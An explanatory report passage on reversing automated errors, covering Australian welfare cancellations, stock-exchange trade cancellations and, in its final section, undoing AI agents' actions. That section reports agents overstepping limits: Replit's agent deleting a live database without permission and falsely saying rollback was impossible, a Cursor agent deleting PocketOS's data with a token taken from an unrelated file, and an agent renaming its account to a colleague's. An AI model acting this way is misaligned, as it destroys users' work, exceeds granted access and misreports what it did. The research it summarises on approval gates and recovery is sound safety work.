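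Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts. Under the settlement, an estate can claim funeral costs, and someone close to the person who died can claim for a psychiatric illness caused by the death. Other people went without food, and a refund in 2020 could not undo the months people had spent hungry or afraid.

The government could have prevented some of this harm by delaying collection until an official had confirmed the woman's fortnightly earnings. An honest mistake would then have meant some worry and a telephone call for her, and a person who really owed A$5,850 would have paid a few months later. A delay wouldn't have protected people who were badly frightened by the first letter, so the department also needed to check its evidence before sending one.

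### Automatic cancellation of jobseekers' payments

In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported on another automated part of the benefits system. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which dates from 2018, jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs collect demerits. Repeated failures can lead to a penalty and eventually to cancellation of the payment, after which the jobseeker loses at least four weeks' income and has to apply again.

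Until April 2022, the law said that the government "must" cancel a jobseeker's payment if they had persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response when there was no reasonable excuse. Someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might deserve to keep their payment.

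Nobody changed the software to reflect the new law, so an official still decided only whether the jobseeker had an excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the payment at once, and nobody made the decision that the new law required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced part of the failure to a misunderstanding inside the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). Its policy staff thought its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant.

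Between April 2022 and July 2024, the agencies unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people in this way. First Nations people made up 46% of them, compared with 16% of the people using the employment service. DEWR later reviewed the cases, intending to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended compensation for 651 people, about two thirds of those affected.

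The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) also shows that officials can learn new information by talking to jobseekers. From July to September 2024, 61% of decisions that a jobseeker was not capable of meeting their requirements were due to newly disclosed information. But the outcome depended heavily on whether the jobseeker was willing and able to explain personal problems to a stranger.

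### Compensation since the Ombudsman's reports

By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 of the 964 people a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445, or close to four weeks of the basic payment. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman found this neither fair nor reasonable, because people had to gather old evidence after a government error and a delay of up to three years. DEWR's first letter didn't tell them when the cancellation had happened.

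DEWR said in its defence that its compensation scheme requires it to work out what each person lost, and that someone whose payment an official would have cancelled anyway had arguably lost nothing. The principle is reasonable, but nobody can be sure years later what an official would have decided. It would be fairer to give jobseekers the benefit of the doubt, since the agencies caused the uncertainty by never asking an official to decide.

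The department has since found problems with other kinds of cancellation. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* covers two further groups. Some people lost payments after refusing or leaving a job, and officials may not have used the required discretion. Others had four weeks to get back in touch with their employment service, but a computer fault generally cancelled their payments too early. The computer fault affected decisions from December 2020 to the end of 2025.

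In October 2026 the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). The evidence rules are lighter than before. A written statement will usually be enough to claim the lost benefit, and extra losses of up to A$250 need little proof. DEWR aims to decide within 90 days. But people still have to apply, even though the government already knows whose payments it stopped and what they were worth. Some people may have found work and no longer been entitled to the benefit, so the government has a reason to check a case before paying, but not necessarily to wait for a claim.

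On 26 October 2026 DEWR brought back some of the penalties. It resumed cancelling payments for people who don't get back in touch within four weeks and suspending payments for people who refuse work. According to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), the same rules led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. The centre and other welfare groups doubt that the agencies have enough staff to handle the extra calls. If they are right, a jobseeker could lose a payment while waiting on the phone to prevent the cancellation.

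Cancellations for persistent failures, the kind that affected the 964, remain on hold until early 2027. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan wrote as head of the department that they would resume only with safeguards, and that the government had committed to human involvement in key parts of the process. In 2022, Parliament also ordered the department to set rules on fairness, transparency and bias in its digital services. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 but has not yet adopted a final version.

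## How stock exchanges cancel erroneous automated trades

An American stock exchange can cancel a faulty automated trade the same day, whereas Australians waited years to get back money that their government had taken on the basis of a faulty calculation. The exchange usually decides within an hour or so whether to cancel a trade, but it does so only for a narrow class of errors. When Knight Capital, a trading firm in New Jersey, sent out millions of orders by mistake in 2012, the exchanges let most of the resulting trades stand.

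### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of trading in shares listed in the United States. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It had once used a feature called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would now never stop if switched on.

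In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The programme began on 1 August. From about 8 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders for customers after Knight had filled their orders. Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer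 orders.

Senior staff at Knight saw almost at once that a large position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to the router, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. At the average rate these positions grew, they would have passed $2 million in about a second, so only an automatic stop could have enforced the limit.

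Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its technicians looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The previous version contained the fault, so this rollback, often a sensible response to a bad update, caused those servers to start sending unwanted orders too.

The firm lost more than $460 million on the unwanted positions, or about $10 million a minute. The loss averaged about $115 per trade over four million trades, so most of the trades would have looked unremarkable by themselves.

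### Which of Knight's trades the exchange cancelled

NYSE identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One affected stock, Wizzard Software, rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before.

The exchange cancelled so few trades because its rules were based on a trade's price, not on whether somebody had made it by mistake. Under a rule that NYSE proposed in the Federal Register (2010), if an event affected 20 or more stocks, the exchange would cancel only trades at least 30% away from a reference price. If the reference price for Wizzard was $3.50, a purchase above that price would qualify only at $4.55 or more. Knight accounted for over half the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%, but a trade 15% above the reference price still stood.

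Knight wanted to cancel more trades to reduce its losses, but the SEC refused, according to Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said that clearly defined rules on which trades the exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty, according to *SEC* (2012), a news note by the law firm CMS.

Traders had lacked that certainty two years earlier. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the last price before the sharpest falls, which affected 286 securities, according to the SEC. Because the exchanges chose this cut-off afterwards, buyers could not have known when they traded that a purchase at 55% below that price would stand but one at 65% below would be cancelled.

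### Checks before an order and limits on prices

Cancellation is the last of three protections in American stock markets. The first is the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset financial limits, have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

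The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight had reviewed its controls, but mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data to generate prices. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders. A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would probably have caught the August 2012 fault.

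Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The settlement was less than 3% of what the accident had cost the firm.

The second protection limits how far a price can move. In 2012, exchanges could pause trading in a stock after a sharp move. The SEC had explained in 2010 that a pause gives other traders time to step in and set a reasonable price. Since 2013, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down has also prevented trades outside a moving price band. The band extends 5% either side of the average trade price over the past five minutes for the largest companies' shares and 10% for most others, with different limits for very low-priced shares. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading pauses for five minutes.

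Bands work well against a sudden jump but may not stop a steady drift, because the average follows the price. A faulty program that bought steadily could therefore push a price a long way without triggering a pause. For example, a stock that rose 1% a minute for 45 minutes would end up more than 50% higher without ever being as much as 5% above its five-minute average.

### How an exchange decides that a trade is clearly erroneous

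The third protection is cancellation under the exchanges' "clearly erroneous" rules. NYSE's *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* sets out the version adopted in 2022. The reference price is normally the last sale on any exchange immediately before the disputed trade, and the exchange cancels the trade if its price is too far from that:

| Reference price or event | Threshold in regular hours, for stocks without price bands | Threshold before 9:30 a.m. |
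|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| $25.01 to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a stock last traded at $40, and at 8 a.m. a broker's faulty software buys 1,000 shares at $45.

1. The threshold is 10%, so the exchange can cancel purchases at $44 or more. This one qualifies because $45 is 12.5% above the reference price.
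2. The broker must send a request by 8:30 with the details of the trade and the reason for thinking it an error. The exchange then notifies the seller's broker, generally within 30 minutes.
3. An officer of the exchange, or an employee the exchange designates, generally decides within 30 minutes of the request. The latest possible time is the start of regular trading the next day.
4. If the officer cancels the trade, the buyer gets back $45,000, the seller gets back the shares, and the exchange removes the trade from the public record of prices.
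5. The seller's broker has 30 minutes to appeal. The appeal panel consists of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a delegate, and representatives of two member firms with no link to either party. It usually rules the same day. If it upholds the decision, the broker that appealed pays $500.

Either side can still take the dispute to arbitration. But neither side can appeal if several exchanges rule together on so many trades that they think the decision must be final immediately.

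If the software had paid $43.90, the trade would stand and the broker would bear the $3,900 loss. The trade at $45 would also stand if the broker sent its request at 8:31. An officer may accept a request up to an hour after the trade, but generally only if the price differed from the reference price by more than three times the threshold, which here means a price above $52.

The exchanges now cancel far fewer trades during regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2022) gives Nasdaq's argument that preventing a bad trade is better than cancelling it, and that traders want to know that a trade inside the price band will stand. Since October 2022, trades inside the band have been final with few exceptions. If the $40 stock had a 10% band, the software could buy at $43.90 at 11 a.m. and the broker could not ask for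 a review. Under the old rules, the regular-hours threshold for that stock was 5%, so the exchange could have cancelled any purchase at $42 or more.

One exception applies when the system calculates a band correctly from a wrong starting price. In Nasdaq's example, a company merges every ten of its $5 shares into one, so each new share should be worth $50, but the stock opens at $5 and trades in a band from $4.50 to $5.50. The exchange can use $50 as the reference price and cancel those trades, even though they were inside the band.

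### Who should bear the loss

Cancelling a trade can impose a loss on someone who may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the seller in the example was a professional dealer who sold 1,000 shares at $45 and, a minute later, bought 1,000 replacements at $43 as the price fell back, making $2,000. If the exchange then cancels the $45 sale, the $43 purchase still stands because it is within the threshold. The dealer is left with 1,000 extra shares that cost $43 and are worth $40, a loss of $3,000. The dealer has therefore paid for part of the software's error, while the software's owner has lost nothing.

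A short deadline reduces this harm because the dealer has less time to make other trades that depend on the first. A fixed threshold lets the dealer work out in advance which trades might be cancelled. The dealer can rely on a sale at $43.90 but has reason to be cautious about one at $45 until the deadline has passed.

The threshold also rises when an error affects many stocks. Before the market opens, an exchange would cancel a trade in our $40 stock at a price 12.5% too high, but would let it stand if the same fault had affected 20 stocks. This makes sense if the aim is to protect everyone who has traded since, but it gives less relief to a firm whose error affects more stocks, and to the people who traded at the distorted prices.

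Cancelling all of Knight's trades would not have returned everyone to their original position, because other investors had traded with each other at prices that Knight's orders had moved, and those trades would have remained. Leaving Knight with the loss was harsh, but Knight was the only party that could have prevented the accident, and the size of the loss gave every other broker a strong reason to check its own router.

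The deadlines suit brokers better than ordinary investors. Only a member firm can ask NYSE to review a trade, so a customer who finds a bad trade after the half-hour deadline has to rely on a broker having noticed it in time.

The two parties can also agree to cancel the trade themselves. At MIAX, a smaller exchange, a firm can use the form *Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal* (2023) to ask for a different price instead of a cancellation. If the buyer in the example paid $43 instead of $45, the dealer would break even and the buyer would bear $3,000 of the cost of its own error. The Cboe options exchanges planned to let traders arrange such changes through a self-service tool from 28 September 2026 (Nikolova, 2026, *Cboe to launch self-service Mutual Adjust/Bust tool in Customer Web Portal*).

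### The Berkshire Hathaway trades of June 2024

On the morning of 3 June 2024, the price bands went wrong. The Consolidated Tape Association, which oversees the shared price feed for NYSE-listed stocks, said that a new software release may have caused the problem. The Stack (2024) reported that the association switched to a data centre running the previous version. At about 9:50 a.m., Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares fell from about $622,000 to $185 within seconds, and NYSE halted trading in them.

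NYSE cancelled all trades in the share between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30 and allowed no appeal, according to KTVZ. The cut-off is exactly 3% below $622,390, so the exchange probably treated that as the last reliable price and applied its 3% threshold. Few people would object, because nobody could reasonably have believed the share was worth $185.

The trades after the halt were harder to judge. Galik (2024), chief executive of Interactive Brokers, describes them in a letter to the SEC, *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*. NYSE didn't cancel the cheap trades until nearly 4 p.m., so the public feed showed $185 as the last price throughout the halt of almost two hours. Many small investors placed orders to buy at whatever price the market offered, apparently expecting to pay about $185. Trading resumed at $648,000 and reached $741,971 within two minutes.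 The share closed at $631,110, leaving anyone who bought at the peak down about $110,000 a share.

The exchanges refused to cancel these trades because they were inside the price bands. The band was 10% on each side, but it was recalculated from the few trades since the reopening, which allowed the price to climb 19% above its level before the fault. Interactive Brokers took over many of its customers' trades and lost about $48 million (Interactive Brokers, 2024). NYSE rejected its claim for compensation, although Galik writes that some other firms received payments.

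Galik wants exchanges to regain the power to cancel trades inside the bands in extraordinary circumstances, perhaps only if most exchanges agree. He argues that nobody can foresee every way complex trading systems will fail. He also proposes narrower bands for shares priced above $10,000, and a reference price that gives weight to the last fair price for several minutes after a system fault.

Galik's firm had $48 million at stake, and its customers could have protected themselves by setting a maximum price, such as $200. Cancelling their purchases would also have taken a good price away from sellers who had done nothing wrong. Galik's criticism of the timing is stronger. If NYSE had cancelled the $185 trades before it reopened the stock, buyers would have seen a realistic price and could have withdrawn their orders. NYSE could have done this by deciding faster under the existing rules, without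 new discretion to undo trades that other people had relied on.

### Trading through the night

The SEC has since approved longer trading hours without giving exchanges that discretion back. Its *Notice of Filing of Amendment Nos. 2 and 3* (2026), issued on 10 April, lets Nasdaq trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, once the shared price feeds can run overnight. The clearly erroneous rules will apply unchanged to the new session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m.

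The price bands operate only in regular hours, so the night session will depend more on the other two protections. Nasdaq will accept only orders that state a price limit. It will reject a buy order priced above the best current offer by more than 10% or 50 cents, whichever is greater. A matching rule will apply to sell orders. For a stock offered at $40, the highest acceptable bid is $44, but for one offered at $2, it is $2.50, or 25% above the offer. With a half-hour deadline like NYSE's, a broker whose software malfunctions at 3 a.m. will need someone on duty to request a cancellation.

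Extending the bands, however, could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values. Participants at an SEC roundtable on round-the-clock trading warned that proposed limits carried this risk, according to *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026). If bad news halved a company's value at midnight, for instance, a tight band would hold the price near its old level, and anyone who bought there would overpay.

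### What shops and platforms lack

An exchange can undo a trade quickly because it has a central record of the time and price, knows the brokers on both sides, and has authority over both under rules they accepted when they joined. It also has a market price to measure the error against. A company's shares are interchangeable, so returning the shares and the money reverses the trade, but it can't reverse what the parties did in the meantime.

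The woman whose camera return was refused has much less to rely on. The retailer knows who she is and has a record of her purchase, but it is a party to the dispute it is judging. No market price shows that the refusal was wrong, so somebody has to find out whose returns are on her file. Appeals Centre Europe is independent of the platforms whose bans it reviews, but it often can't get the record and can't compel a platform to restore an account.

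The incentives differ too. Knight lost money on its own mistakes, while a retailer that wrongly refuses a refund keeps the $500.

Retailers and platforms could still copy the automatic pause, which doesn't require an outside authority. If a retailer's software normally recommended warnings or denials for 1% of returns and the rate jumped to 5% one morning, the retailer could suspend the software and have staff decide until someone found the reason. A platform could do the same when account bans suddenly rose, although it would need a way to keep blocking obvious fraud during the pause.

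## Undoing the actions of AI agents

When an AI agent makes a mistake, there is often no single body that can cancel it, as a stock exchange can cancel a mistaken trade. An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through other software, so in a single task it may change one company's database, move money through another and send a message through a third. Each company decides which actions it will undo and how soon after the action it must be asked.

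### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted the application's live database without permission. In a message to Lemkin quoted by Fortune (2025), it said it had "destroyed months of work in seconds."

In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then wrote that "the rollback did work". IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports that a Replit spokesman said the agent had hallucinated. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. Replit has since made the agent search that documentation. NDTV reported that Replit also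 began separating development databases from live ones, and that its chief executive promised Lemkin a refund.

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which sells booking software to car-rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, it found that a set of login details didn't match and decided, without asking anyone, to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token, which works like a password, in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

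Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which differs from Crane's on several points. Crane wrote that he had created the token only to manage web addresses, and that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens limited to one project, but concedes that its set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. In both versions, Crane did not know that his token could delete anything in his account.

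The two also disagree about backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so the newest copy he could use was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. By Sunday 26 April he had his data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restoration took 30 minutes. That time is counted from when the two men made contact, and the rental firms had been without their recent bookings since Friday.

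In both incidents the data survived, but the person who needed it had reason to think it was gone. Lemkin could have spent weeks rebuilding a database that he could restore. The agents' explanations were little help. When Crane asked his agent why it had acted, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That is plausible, but a language model composes such explanations afterwards, so they aren't a record of the cause. Replit's agent also readily admitted its fault, but it was wrong about the backups.

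### What makes an action reversible

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it would take to undo them. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing and need no undoing. A reversible action, such as creating a file, has an exact inverse, which in this case is deleting the file. A compensable action, such as booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee, can only be offset. The paper's examples of irreversible actions are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of data that exists nowhere else.

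The same command can belong to different classes depending on how it is issued. Until the week of the PocketOS incident, a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through its programming interface (API), which agents use, took effect at once. Railway's staff knew about the difference. In a help-forum thread called *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told a customer asking about a volume deleted on 13 April that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

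*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent undoing the action must be able to write that state back without help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. PocketOS failed the second condition because only Railway could reach the disaster backups. An email to a customer fails the third condition once the customer receives it.

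### A refund in four steps

Suppose the camera retailer accepts the woman's appeal and gives the remaining work to an agent. The agent has to correct her record, refund her $500, email her the news, and delete the passport scan she sent to prove her identity.

| Step | What to save beforehand | How to undo it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove her son's returns from her record | The old entries and the record's version number | Write the old entries back | Reversible |
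| Refund $500 | The payment reference | Ask her to repay it, or charge her again with permission | Compensable |
| Email her | The text and the address | Send a correction | Compensable |
| Delete the passport scan | A second copy, if the retailer may keep one | Restore the copy | Irreversible without a copy |

A carefully designed system saves the information needed to undo each step before taking it. One way to do this is to have the agent choose the action and an ordinary script carry it out. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that the script can also create an "undo file", which describes the original state or the exact steps needed to return to it.

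Suppose the agent has opened the file of another customer with the same name, and an employee notices after the email has gone out. The agent should generally work backwards, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. It should send a correction, recover the $500, and then restore the record. If it restored the record first, this customer's file would show no reason for her refund, and the retailer's fraud software might flag her. Sending the correction promptly also gives her less time to spend the money. If she has already spent it and can't repay, the retailer may have to bear the loss.

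The deletion goes last so that a failure at any earlier step leaves the passport scan intact. If each of the other three steps fails 2% of the time, about 59 in every 1,000 tasks will stop before the deletion. If the agent deleted the scan first, it would lose the document in all 59, and some of those customers would have to send it again. The agent should also send the email after the refund, since otherwise it might tell the customer about a payment that never happens.

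### Compensating for each step

Database researchers call this arrangement a saga. Garcia-Molina and Salem described it in 1987 for long tasks that a database couldn't hold open as a single transaction. Each step takes effect separately and has a compensating action ready. If step four fails, the software runs the compensating actions for steps three, two and one.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe two systems that bring this idea to language-model agents. SagaLLM works out the compensating actions while planning the task. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, divides its repairs into small batches and saves a checkpoint for each. Its "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken so that it can reverse the latest one first. STRATUS keeps or reverses each batch based on a measure of the fault's severity. This suits cloud services, whose operators already measure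 things such as error rates. It would be harder to use for the camera refund, because the retailer has no similar measure to show that the agent has paid the wrong woman.

Users can also change their minds halfway through a task that is going well. Zhai and colleagues have the agent find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, and go back to just before it. In simulated tasks such as planning an event, this produced results about as good as starting over, while discarding less than a tenth as much finished work. They also argue that once an agent has booked a ticket with a cancellation fee, being more intelligent won't help it avoid the fee, so the way to reduce such costs is to postpone the booking or find a seller with better terms.

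### Going back to a checkpoint

A complete checkpoint for an agent includes both the state of the files or data it is working on and its context, meaning the instructions, results and earlier conclusions that the model reads before choosing its next step. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves both together at each decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint, write a short note about what went wrong, and restart from it with the note in its context.

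An agent running GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of 82 long engineering tasks when it could only continue from its current state, and 87.8% when it could rewind. Fifty runs that had already failed were also each continued both ways. Of these, 8% succeeded without rewinding and 30% succeeded with it.

Restoring only half of the checkpoint, either the agent's context or its files, worked badly. With only its context restored, the agent completed 43.9% of the tasks, fewer than with no rewinding at all. Its context came from an earlier point, but the changes it had since made and abandoned were still on the disk. With only its files restored, it completed 65.9%.

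The tests did make it easy for the agent to notice its mistakes, because the benchmark reported which requirement it had missed after each failed attempt. Agents in real use often get no such message. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run, long before the visible failure. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed its effects.

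Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Checkpoints of an agent also don't capture all the effects of its actions. In one simulated company, an agent that needed to contact a colleague called Alex Turner renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Restoring its memory would not have restored the account's name. Similarly, AgentRewind restores the files in the agent's workspace but can't undo requests to outside services.

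### Keeping the work done since the mistake

Restoring an earlier state can also erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that a second person had edited after the agent. Restoring the saved copy recovered the original text exactly but erased the second person's edit. Comparing and merging the three versions kept that edit when the changes were in separate paragraphs. When the changes overlapped, the software left the conflict unresolved. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that someone had added later.

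A fuller method, known as rewind, repair and replay, dates from 2002. The operator returns the whole system to its state before the error and fixes the cause. The system then repeats everything its users did in the meantime. It must log what users meant to do, such as "delete message 12", instead of which bytes changed on the disk, because the repair may have moved the message.

Crane and his customers had to do something like this by hand. After restoring the three-month-old backup, they reconstructed bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. If PocketOS had kept a log of bookings somewhere other than the deleted volume, software could have replayed the missing three months in order.

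A replay may contradict what people have already seen. Suppose an email company rewinds its server by a day to install a virus filter, and the filter now blocks a message that a user read and answered yesterday. The company can leave a note in its place. It could also avoid some contradictions by holding outgoing messages for a few minutes. The camera retailer could do the same with its email to the customer.

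### How a restored agent can pay twice

Suppose the retailer's system saves the agent's state at 10:00, the agent refunds the $500 at 10:01, and the server crashes at 10:02. The system then restores the agent to its 10:00 state. The first refund still stands at the bank, but the agent's context has no record of it, so the agent issues another and the customer receives $1,000 in total.

Ordinary software prevents duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique reference that it sends with the payment request. If the bank receives a second request with the same key, it returns the result of the first and moves no more money. Wang and colleagues explain that this protection can fail with an AI agent because the model writes the request again each time and may word it differently. If the software computes the key from the wording, "refund for camera" and "camera return refund" produce different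 keys, and the bank treats them as separate payments.

The key should therefore come from something the model doesn't write, such as the woman's appeal number. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also recommends recording the intended action and its key before contacting the outside service. If the agent fails at that point, its replacement finds the record and tries again with the same key.

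An agent can also pay twice because a message gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated 12 business tasks, including subscription renewals and wire transfers, in which the service carried out the agent's request but its confirmation never arrived. The main study used two small Llama models that are far behind today's best. Without the fault, the agents completed 83.5% of the trials. When the researchers repeated the successful trials with the confirmation lost, the agents completed only 46.7%. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53.3% of all trials.

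Attaching a key to every request reduced duplicates only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 services checked for keys. For those three, duplicates fell to zero, and the success rate for wire transfers rose from 65% to 100%. Retrying was harmless if the fault occurred before the service had changed anything, but if it occurred halfway through a task with several parts, neither keys nor the agent's own log of its actions was enough.

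Sah and colleagues found that commercial models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, show a similar gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. A more capable agent could check whether the refund had gone through, but only if the bank provided a way to do so. Otherwise it would have to guess, and it would do better to stop and tell someone that the refund's status is unknown.

### Looking for a way back before acting

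Instead of waiting for a mistake, software can check beforehand whether it would know how to undo an action. Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, uses a hand-written list of the ways to reverse each of an agent's tools. It looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action and scores each step from 0 to 1. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

score of the sequence = min(scores of its steps)

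For example, restoring the woman's record might score 1 and recovering the refund 0.9, but restoring a deleted passport scan would score 0 because it is impossible. If the agent proposed all three actions together, the sequence would score 0, and POLAR would block it because it blocks anything below 0.8.

Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models often did worse. On the shop tasks, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.38 to 0.17. One likely reason is that customers often want things that are hard to reverse, so a block stops the agent from doing its job. The scores don't measure how much harm the blocks prevented.

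Waghmare and Sufi's system, Reversibility Classes, asks a person to approve such actions instead of blocking them. It sorts 536 tools into five levels, from R0 for tools that change nothing to R4 for those whose actions are hardest to undo, including tools that send anything to outsiders. R0 contains 333 of the tools, and more than half of the other 203 are in R4.

These labels are still drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, and the new rating matched the draft label in only 75 cases. In 67 of the other 73, the new rating was higher, meaning the action was judged harder to undo. Some of the disagreement was about scope, such as whether changing a document counts as irreversible if the change automatically notifies other people.

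They then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when the system would have asked for approval. In 29 runs they could link a successful attack on the agent to a particular action, and the system would have asked about all 29. A simple rule of asking before every change would have caught 18. The system would have caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read private data. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the system would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. The system would therefore have caught more attacks than the simple rule while interrupting users about as often.

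### When a person should approve a step

If the retailer's agent handles 1,000 refunds and a person spends 30 seconds approving each of the four steps, the approvals take about 33 hours. If the person approves only the deletions, they take about eight. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that constant requests lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. This is consistent with the experiments in which people approved much of an agent's overreach. They propose asking for approval when the agent is very uncertain, when an action affects someone other than the user, or before a consequential step that is hard to reverse. A request for approval can prevent a mistaken payment only if it arrives before the agent pays.

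The retailer could avoid even those eight hours by moving each scan to a folder that empties after two days. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". When an action is reversible, it is often enough to notify the user afterwards. Microsoft's *Pattern 9C*, a guide for software designers, advises telling users that the AI has changed something and giving them a way to reverse it. One common failure it lists is that users can't tell which change their correction applies to.

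When an agent does escalate a step to a person, the notice has to contain enough for that person to refuse. The request in the PocketOS case identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers. A useful notice would have stated:

- what the action would do, in plain words: delete the live database that car-rental firms were using, along with its backups;
- what the user had asked for, which was routine work in the test environment and did not include deleting anything;
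- who could reverse the deletion, how, and until when;
- what the agent had already done, including taking a token from an unrelated file;
- what would happen if nobody answered, which should be that the deletion does not go ahead.

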